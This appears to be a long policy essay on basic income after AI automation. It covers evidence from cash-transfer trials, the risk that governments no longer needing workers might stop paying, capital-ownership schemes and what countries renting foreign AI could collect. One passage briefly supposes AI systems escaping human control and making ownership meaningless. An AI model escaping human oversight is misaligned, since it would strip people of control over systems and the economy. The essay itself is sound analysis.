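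The German recipients also seem to have gained little from bargaining. Their pay did not rise, and they spent less time looking for other jobs. On average, they said a pay cut of 10.6% would make them quit, compared with 10.8% in the control group. The payment replaced about 62% of their usual take-home pay, close to what unemployment insurance replaces in the average rich country, but they were no more likely to leave their jobs. This fits Drugge's argument that people would still lose a lot by quitting, even with a basic income. The payment was also temporary, so anyone who quit would soon have needed another job.

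*Basic Income*, a May 2026 press release from WU Vienna, a university that took part in the trial, is more hopeful, reporting that many recipients said a safety net had improved their bargaining position and reduced their stress. Both accounts could be right, since a worker may feel freer because she could leave, even if she never asks for a raise. Recipients did become more satisfied with their work in the second half of the trial, and some of that improvement lasted. But a worker's sense of security does not show that her employer has lost power over her.

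There is less evidence on harmful relationships. UBI Works, a group that campaigns for basic income, says in *Sam Altman's Basic Income Study* that some American recipients were able to leave abusive homes. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant net change in marriage or divorce. This is consistent with those reports, because only a third of participants lived with a partner, and a few people leaving violent homes would barely affect the average. In another GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, the economist Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2019) found that cash given to either spouse reduced physical violence by husbands, so cash may make some relationships safer even when nobody leaves.

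The American payments made people more interested in starting a business but did not significantly increase the number who did. Participants started small businesses, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in a block of flats. Self-employment did not increase significantly in Germany either. Kenya is the clearest case of people using a basic income to stop working for others. A few hundred dollars can stock a village shop there, whereas a new business in Ohio would usually cost far more and face much larger competitors.

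### Why none of these programmes tests the AI case

Most of the payments were too small or ended too soon for people to rely on. Alaska's 2026 payment was a tenth of the $12,000 a year that many campaigners want. The American trial paid one adult per household, and households averaged three people, so the payment came to about $333 a month for each member. Anyone who gave up a career during these trials would have had to find work again when the payments stopped. In the final year, American recipients took more steps to find jobs, and the gap in employment narrowed after the trial ended. A permanent income might reduce work more, or it might give people time to retrain or build a business, as the 12-year promise did in Kenya.

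The money also came from outside the groups that received it. Donors paid for most of the trials, and casino customers and oil companies funded the Cherokee and Alaskan payments. Even in Finland, the government did not raise taxes on the participants to pay for the experiment. The trials therefore measured the effect of receiving a basic income but not of paying for one. A national scheme would need higher taxes, which could also discourage work. If those taxes reduced spending in local shops by as much as the payments raised it, they would offset the extra spending that seems to have protected jobs in Alaska.

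Employers had no reason to respond to most of these trials either. The 107 German recipients lived in a country of more than 80 million people, and a firm would not raise pay or improve shifts for everyone because one employee had a private income. If all its workers could afford to leave, it might have to, or it could automate their jobs sooner. Researchers can look for such effects in Alaska and the Kenyan villages, where whole communities received money, but the payments there were small.

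People in all these programmes could still work for pay, which is the most important difference from life after full automation. The Ohio bookkeeper could add $1,000 a month to her salary, or live on it while she looked for a better job. After full automation, the payment would have to cover the mortgage as well as the groceries, and she could not make up for a cut by working.

Even the encouraging German results on mental health may depend on work. Bohmann and colleagues think it probably helped that recipients kept their jobs, which gave them a daily routine, company and a sense of purpose as well as pay. The results may therefore not apply to someone who has lost her profession to AI and has only the basic income.

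## Would the payments last if workers were no longer needed?

If the Ohio family lived entirely on a basic income, they could lose their house after a cut like Alaska's in 2016. They could vote against the politicians responsible. But governments have also listened to ordinary people because they needed their work, taxes and military service, which people could threaten to withhold. Several writers fear that once governments could get all this from AI, the payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it.

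### What people can withhold

Today the driver pays tax on his wages. He can also strike, and if enough drivers join him, shops run out of food. His daughter may join the army, where she could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The state therefore has reasons to keep such families healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' dependence on people's work protects people at least as much as elections do. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

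*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives an ancient example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was cheap enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

AI could remove each kind of leverage. Korinek and Lockwood note that rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income, so a government without workers to tax would have to rely on the profits of AI companies for revenue. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police officers, including those who would have refused an order. Strikes would no longer disrupt production, because AI would be doing the work.

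A government that relies on the family's taxes needs the family to do well, but a basic income could reverse this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once the family lives on the government's payments, the government has economic leverage over the family. They don't think anyone has to plan this. A police force might buy surveillance software because it costs less than officers, and a finance ministry might favour AI companies because they pay most of the tax.

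### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil earns little extra by educating its people, so it may not do so. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. Company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

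But oil money alone does not determine how a government treats people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and each earned a little over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, is therefore wrong to describe most Omanis as living in abject poverty.

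Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared a revolt. Where the threat was credible, as in Oman, rulers provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people living under an AI-powered state, because the state could detect most revolts early and defeat the rest with drones.

Established democracies have done better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is the usual example. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a much richer and more unequal Norway as the best outcome we could expect by default. Everyone would live well, but people who started without capital would have almost no chance of gaining power.

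This evidence is encouraging for rich democracies, but it is limited because every government so far has needed its people. Even with its oil, Norway has needed people to work and police its streets, and about 70% of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, much of it from people who work.

### When owners might prefer force

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a government that acts on behalf of the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt and seize that capital. The government can pay for public services, which workers would lose by revolting, or for repression. As automation shifts income to owners, buying off the workers becomes more and more expensive, while repression still costs the same share of output. The government eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very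 expensive.

The model also shows how owners could turn against a democracy. Suppose repression costs 30% of output and has a 10% chance of failing, in which case owners lose everything. When capital earns 40% of income, repression would use up three-quarters of what owners earn, so they would tolerate taxes of up to roughly 78% before they preferred a coup. When capital earns all income, repression takes only 30% of it, and owners would prefer a coup to any tax rate above:

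1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) = 37%

American governments collect about 25% of output in tax, and a basic income of $12,000 would cost about another 13%, bringing the total to 38%, just over the limit. If AI surveillance reduced the cost of repression to 5% of output, the limit would fall to 14.5%, well below what governments already collect. The costs of repression in this example are invented, but they show why cheap surveillance matters to the argument.

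The model leaves out much of what restrains people. The owners in it care only about money and act together, but real owners compete with one another, and many would fear that a coup might put a general in charge of their companies. History is also more mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico's government used force against miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Oman's government did both in the 1970s, defeating a rebellion while building schools and clinics.

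The model also assumes that workers own no capital. If they owned enough shares to live on, a democracy could manage with lower taxes, and owners would gain less from a coup unless they took the workers' shares too.

### From charity to a kill switch

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that would produce most of society's income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs. The table applies the ranking to the bookkeeper.

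| Arrangement | What citizens control | What she could do if payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Charity from the rich | Nothing | Ask the donors to start again |
| Basic income | Their votes for a government that can tax and regulate companies | Vote for a different government, or sue if the law guarantees the payment |
| Public wealth fund | The same votes, and through the government, the fund's shares | Vote for a government that will pay out the fund's dividends, which it can collect even from companies that move abroad |
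| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | If only state payments stopped, keep collecting dividends. If the company stopped paying, vote against its directors or sell, where the rules allow |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines that they can redirect, shut down or destroy | Switch off her machines |

The order is approximate. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic fund with a large block of votes might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholdings.

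Charity and kill switches, the two ends of the ranking, are not serious policy proposals. Charity would last only as long as rich people made giving a condition of cooperating with one another, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who wants to rely on that. They also admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be very dangerous. They include kill switches to show what secure control of capital would mean at its most extreme. People who could switch off robots would have something like the power to strike, even after nobody needed their labour.

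One household's strike would achieve little. If the bookkeeper switched off one delivery robot out of a million, no shopkeeper would notice, and she would lose whatever the robot earned, so she would need many other owners to join her. The police might arrest the organizers, and hackers might trigger the switches. Still, the government would have to seize or replace the machines to defeat such a strike, whereas it can end a basic income by not sending the money.

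### Do pensions show that the payments would last?

Nearly every rich country already pays large sums to people whose labour it does not need, including pensioners and disabled people. Trammell and Ho think such payments could continue indefinitely. If a rich man evades his taxes today, other people's taxes pay for the courts that pursue him, and those people keep paying because the courts would pursue them too. This system could work even if none of the taxpayers were workers.

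Pensioners are only a partial precedent, because they have allies whose labour the country needs. Most workers expect to draw a pension one day, and many would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. Disabled people who have never worked are a closer comparison, and governments often treat them less generously. In the United States in 2026, the main federal benefit for them pays a single person at most $994 a month, about half the average retirement pension, and they can lose it if they save more than $2,000.

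*The UBI dystopia*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cites the treatment of Australians who live on government payments as a warning. In Robodebt, Australia's best-known scandal of this kind, the government used a faulty automated calculation between 2015 and 2019 to demand about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people who had received benefits. The demands had no legal basis, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel them. The people affected could vote throughout, but it took court cases to get their money back. The courts did work for them, even though they had little economic power.

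### Why give people capital instead of cash?

People who feared that their basic income would end could use some of it to buy shares, bonds or a small farm, but becoming independent this way would be slow. If the bookkeeper saved a tenth of her $12,000 payment every year and earned 5% after inflation, she would have about $39,700 after 20 years. A 3% dividend would then pay her about $1,190 a year, or about a tenth of her basic income.

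Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why a government might provide the capital itself. One is that people may save too little or invest badly because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. This is a fairly weak reason to replace cash altogether, because the government could put part of each payment into a broad index fund unless the recipient opted out. That would help people who never got round to saving, while still letting someone spend the money on an urgent operation.

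Another argument is that concentrated control of capital could harm everyone. In an economy of self-replicating drones, a few very rich people might use their machines to gain political power. Widespread ownership would then protect people's neighbours as well as themselves, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would. Each household would probably buy too little capital, because it would consider only its own benefit. This is a better argument for giving people capital and for restricting its sale. But it supports only forms of ownership that spread control, which excludes index funds whose managers cast all the votes.

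The remaining reason is that large investors have advantages over small ones. They can buy into private companies and vote their shares as a block. Trammell and Ho think a public fund might therefore manage citizens' capital more efficiently than citizens could. But this would give control back to officials. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow and that powerful interests would try to capture them. If people had a right to move between several competing funds, the funds would keep many of the advantages of size, and their managers would have a reason to serve members.

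### Which safeguards would hold?

**Property rights.** Governments can take people's shares, just as they can stop payments. In late 2010 Hungary's government told about three million people with private pension accounts to transfer their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights. About 97% did, and the government gained assets worth roughly a tenth of the country's annual output. A government could also let people keep their shares but tax away the dividends.

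Shares would be harder to take if ordinary people held the same kind as the rich. A government could easily single out special citizens' accounts, but a tax on all dividends would also anger wealthy owners, who have lawyers and lobbyists. Even owners whose property is secure can lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. And if AI systems escaped human control, legal ownership might mean nothing. Growiec and colleagues concede that redistribution policies would then become irrelevant.

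**Constitutional entitlements.** Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet basic needs, and that a public fund could have a duty to pay citizens a set percentage. Benefits created by ordinary American law have much weaker protection. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that people who have paid Social Security taxes have no property right to the benefits, so Congress can reduce them. A constitutional right would be harder to remove, especially if, unlike Alaska's dividend, it specified the amount and needed no yearly vote.

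South Africa's constitution includes a right to social assistance. In 2017, when the government had failed to arrange a lawful way to keep paying more than 17 million grants, the Constitutional Court ordered the payments to continue, and they did. But courts have no police force of their own and depend on the government to carry out their orders, and this government was disorganized rather than hostile.

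Independent trustees could hold the public's shares and pay dividends without waiting for a budget vote. This would prevent a legislature from quietly cutting the dividend to fill a deficit, which is the most likely threat while democracy still works. A government with a large enough majority could still replace the trustees or change the law that protected them. The trustees could keep some assets abroad to limit what any one government could seize, but citizens would then depend on foreign courts.

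**Voting rights.** *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, replies to fears of disempowerment that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less, because AI systems would advise politicians, draft the laws and carry them out in ways that few people could follow. Huang and Manning fear that citizens who no longer fund the government would lose influence over it, which they sum up as "no representation without taxation". A government can serve people who pay it little, as it does with children, students and many pensioners. But their votes, or their relatives' votes, count because officials accept election results. A government that controlled an automated army could more easily reject those results.

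**Bans on borrowing.** Trammell and Ho note that a government might restrict borrowing against a future basic income, as American law does for Social Security. This would protect the bookkeeper from lenders but not from cuts by the government. It might even make the payments less secure, because banks that had lent money against millions of people's future payments would have a strong reason to lobby against any cut.

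None of these safeguards would stop a government that commanded a loyal automated army and was willing to break the law. They would work better if enforcement still depended on people. A government is less likely to ignore a court order to pay the bookkeeper if it relies on police officers and soldiers whose families live on the same payments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these rules to be mainly a stopgap, because countries that kept people in these roles could fall behind those that did not.

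Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and would develop tools that keep people useful for as long as possible. They accept that these measures would only delay the problem.

The time could be valuable, because workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Huang and Manning want to spread ownership now for this reason, and *Position* recommends that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, making a promise early does not by itself make it last, because owners reconsider as their capital grows. Acting early would help most if it changed who held the shares or who controlled the police and army, because a law that only promised future payments would be much easier to undo.

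## What would people get in countries that own little AI?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but people everywhere use AI or could lose work to it. Unlike the Ohio family, a bookkeeper in Leeds or Nairobi lives outside the country that is home to most of the leading AI companies. She could lose her clients to the same model, and her old forum answers may have helped to train it, but the Sanders fund would pay her nothing. Her own government would have to find another way to pay her.

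### How the income leaves

Suppose two countries each have an income of $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to local owners of capital. AI then takes over half of the work in both, and firms in each country pay an AI company the $30 they used to pay in wages for that work. All the company's shareholders live in one of the countries, the owning country. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the owning country's income rises to $130 and the renting country's falls to $70.

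The owning country could take half of the company's $60 profit and use it to replace all the wages its workers lost. The renting country can tax the $30 of sales within its borders, and a 10% levy would raise $3. But the shareholders live abroad, so it can't tax their dividends, capital gains or wealth. An ordinary tax on company profits may raise less than the levy, because the local branch can pay its profit to the parent company as a licence fee and deduct the fee from its taxable profit.

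Renting AI doesn't have to make a country poorer. If competition cut the price of the AI from $30 to $5, the country's income would be $95. If the displaced workers also found other work worth $20, its income would be $115, more than it started with. The country loses a lot only if the AI stays expensive and the workers can't find other work.

Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model. Before taxes, the income of a country's residents is:

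(1 − a) × hardware income + wages + (1 − b) × AI software income

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of hardware and software that foreigners own. If full automation cut wages almost to zero and foreigners owned 80% of both, residents would receive about 20% of the economy's income. The formula leaves out anything residents own abroad, which could make up for some of the loss.

### A country that rents its AI

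Wossnig simulated a country like Britain, with 2,000 households, a business sector and a government, along with the rest of the world. People work alongside robots in routine jobs and alongside AI in cognitive ones. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee, assumed to be about an eighth of national output. In the main runs the company spends the fee on assets inside the country, so it gradually buys up local businesses.

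| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Government's net worth, in years of output | Wealth Gini | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI | 0 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| No tax, and 80% of compute abroad | 0 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% digital levy on AI revenue, saved | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out equally | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |
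| Local compute, robot tax and digital levy | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.531 | 48% |

If competition pushes down the return on hardware, as Wossnig assumes, local data centres make no difference in the long run, because the lasting profit comes from the model weights and leaves the country as a licence fee wherever the chips are. But local data centres would matter a great deal if Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware owners will eventually receive nearly all the income, provided local people owned them.

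Wossnig describes a choice between paying people now and building a public stake. For Britain, 4% of output is about £120 billion a year, or £1,740 for each resident. If the government invested that sum every year instead of paying it out, and earned 5% after inflation, the fund would hold about £57,500 per resident after 20 years. It could then pay out 3% a year, about £1,725 each, without any further tax. Until then, people who lost their jobs would get nothing from it.

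Foreign ownership falls further in the run that pays the money out than in the run that saves it, so the simulation doesn't show that saving is the better way to keep ownership at home. But the two runs also use different taxes. The 30% tax falls entirely on the foreign company's licence fee, which makes up only about a third of the revenue that the digital levy covers. A fairer test would use the same tax in both runs and change only what the government does with the money.

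The 69% figure could also be much too low or much too high. If the foreign company could charge more as AI became essential, foreign ownership would reach 82%, and if AI businesses took over a growing share of the economy's output, it would reach 95% or more. If the company instead spent the whole fee on goods to take home, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be about 30% lower. If competition from open-weight models eliminated the fee, foreign ownership would also fall towards zero, and the government would have no fee to tax.

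### Countries that are slow to automate

Poorer countries could lose investment even if they never rent much AI. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models a world of 17 regions in which automation advances ten times faster than its recent pace. In this scenario, capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060, still well short of full automation.

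By 2050 the American economy is more than 70% larger than it would otherwise have been, but world output has hardly changed. Firms automate at once in countries where labour is expensive, but wait where it is cheap because they gain less by replacing people. Investors move their money to where returns are higher. China does not adopt the newest technology until 2046, and growth slows in India and Africa too.

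Benzell and Ye tested policies only for the United States and did not simulate payments from rich countries to poor ones. A basic income of $5,000 a year for each American adult makes the lowest-earning 76% better off if an income tax or a consumption tax pays for it. If the United States alone raises its corporate tax to pay for it, businesses leave and every group is worse off. Benzell and Ye note that this tax would work better if countries raised it together.

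They also looked briefly at more extreme automation, in which capital earns 90% of income or more. At first, so much investment leaves Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa that their governments cannot afford the welfare payments they had planned. Later, world growth is so fast that governments have more tax revenue than they need. Even if that is right, people would have to get through the years before that revenue arrived.

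### What one government could do

| Option | Which income it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares in foreign AI companies | Profits from customers all over the world | The country needs the money first |
| Tax AI sales | Spending by local customers | Companies can raise prices or book sales elsewhere, and the United States may retaliate |
| Take stakes in local data centres | Rent paid for local hardware | It misses the profit on model weights |

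**Foreign shares.** A country with little AI industry of its own can buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway's fund has long held large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft, and the state funds of Singapore and Qatar bought shares in Anthropic before it listed. Norway could afford this because it saved its oil money. LabourList (2026) complains that Britain did not do the same with its own resources.

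If Britain borrowed £100 billion now to buy AI shares, each resident's part would be about £1,450. A 5% payout would be £72 a year, but interest at 5% would use it all up, so people would gain only if the shares also rose in value. In Kenya, the same purchase per person would cost most of a year's national output.

Foreign shareholders also depend on the laws of the companies' home country. The Sanders levy would dilute all existing shareholders' stakes by half, including those of British or Norwegian public funds, but pay the proceeds only to Americans.

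**Sales taxes** need no money up front and apply whether the company runs its model in Oregon or London. But Wossnig found that a company could escape part of the tax by booking its British sales in a low-tax country. In one set of runs, this cut tax revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

The United States also treats such taxes as discrimination against its companies. It investigated several countries' digital taxes between 2019 and 2021 and threatened tariffs of 25%. Canada and India have since dropped their taxes. Britain would have to weigh any revenue from an AI levy against the damage tariffs could do to its exporters.

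The Labour MP Liam Byrne wants Britain to bargain with what AI companies need from it. His *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped create private value. Electricity is the clearest example of what these companies need. Another 315 data centre projects have applied to join the British grid, although some applications are probably speculative, and Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some equity to connect five years sooner.

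The sums would be modest if a country owned equity only in data centres. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth around $2 billion. If that stake earned 7% a year, each British resident would receive about $2 a year, or about $42 if the country held the same stake in 20 such campuses.

Byrne would build on the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The technology secretary launched it in April 2026 (Kendall 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). Mason puts its size at £500 million, or about £7 per resident, but it could still pay off handsomely if one of its companies became as successful as Anthropic.

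Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests that companies could give shares to a Citizens' Ownership Fund in return for access to national computing infrastructure. Through those shares, the fund would get part of the companies' profit from model weights. A British start-up might give up equity for time on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to, because it already uses far more compute than that machine could supply.

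*US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organization, argues that the Sanders plan would not work in Britain because the companies are not British. The institute thinks Britain should start instead with workers' know-how. It worries that when people use AI tools at work, they teach the tools' makers how to do their jobs. It wants firms to negotiate contracts that protect this know-how, workers to have a say in how it is used for training, and the government to treat it as a strategic asset.

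This could help a firm whose methods are rare. The consumer goods company that IFOW describes feared that handing over data about its supply chain would threaten its whole business. Protecting data would do less for the bookkeeper in Leeds, because a developer can learn ordinary bookkeeping from firms in many other countries. Protection also earns nobody any money unless someone later sells access to the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they do not train on business customers' data by default, so the greater risk may come from other software suppliers and from staff who use personal accounts.

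### South Korea's chip windfall

Leicht argues in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* that only the United States will keep a lasting tax base in an AI age. South Korea is a counterexample for now, because Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips that AI data centres need. In the first half of 2026, Samsung earned an operating profit of 146.7 trillion won and SK hynix earned 98.2 trillion won (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*).

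The government plans to put the extra tax revenue into a Future Fund, which is expected to start next year with at least 200 trillion won, or about $150 billion (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). The fund is meant to support young people, new industries, regional development and education (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026), not to pay dividends.

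President Lee Jae-myung told The Economist in June that part of the excess profits from AI should go to ordinary people through something like a basic income, Segye Ilbo reported. The ruling party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, has now proposed a national dividend called the "K-Bonus". Real household income fell 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 despite the chip boom, according to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026). Some analysts think the government could use 7.8 trillion won of the fund's planned spending to pay everyone about 150,000 won ($114).

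The K-Bonus is still a proposal. A fiscal researcher told the Korea Times that the fund's rules allow the government to move money between existing programmes but not to start a new one, so parliament would have to approve a supplementary budget. The opposition calls the plan a handout to win votes and warns that it would add to inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates.

Investing the Future Fund's reserve would give Koreans nearly as much each year as the K-Bonus would give them once. The reserve will be about 129 trillion won. If the government invested all of it and paid out 5% a year, each of the country's 51 million people would receive about 126,000 won. To keep up these payments, the government could not spend the reserve when chip profits fell.

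South Korea also plans to give people AI itself. From December 2026, all 51 million residents are due to get a free chatbot with no usage limits, according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026). It will run on Korean models, so less of the spending should leave the country than if the government bought subscriptions from OpenAI. Few other countries have both the models and the chip profits to do the same.

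### Could a global fund pay everyone?

A global fund could pay people wherever they live. In a 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits. Companies might sign because they would owe nothing unless they made such profits.

In the report's example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It then owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. downes.ca's *Predistribution over Redistribution* says that a company earning 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits. That is a mistake, because the donation would be 1.81% of world output, which is 18% of the company's profits:

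(0.9 × 1%) + (9 × 20%) = 1.81

With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the donation would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or $265 for each person on Earth. This is close to the $274 a year that GiveDirectly pays people in its Kenyan trial, so it could change lives in poor countries. Today's profits would raise very little. If Nvidia had signed and earned its latest quarterly profit every quarter for a year, it would owe about $1.4 billion, or 17 cents a person.

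No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. If one did, the courts of its home country would have to enforce the contract, and that country's government might prefer to keep the money for its own citizens. A company can also change its promise before paying anything, as OpenAI did. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and said anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company instead.

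Equal Right, a group that campaigns for a basic income, would rely on taxes. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a global fund with several sources of income, including:

- a levy of 10–15% on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion
- taxes on AI chips and data centres
- royalties for training data
- shares in AI companies
- contributions from firms that replace workers with AI

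The group expects the revenue levy alone to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at the industry's present size. If $50 billion were shared among all 8.2 billion people, each would get about $6. The fund could do far more by paying only the poorest. Giving $274 a year to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $220 billion a year.

Equal Right does not say who would make companies pay. No world tax authority exists, so national governments would have to collect the money and pass it on. More than 140 countries have agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Most of the companies that an AI fund would need to tax are American.

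Poor countries have little power to make AI companies contribute. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution*, which argues for a global dividend, points out that the countries most exposed to disruption from AI often lack both the tax base to cushion job losses and the leverage to demand a share. A large market such as the European Union could require companies to contribute in return for access to its customers. Kenya could try the same, but a company would lose much less by leaving Kenya than by leaving the EU.

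The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that there is little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Poor countries have usually grown richer by selling rich ones goods made with cheap labour, and this would no longer work if machines were cheaper than their workers. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in aid, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%. If the United States gave the rest of the world the same share of the $350 billion a year hoped for from the Sanders fund, each person there would receive about 15 cents a year.
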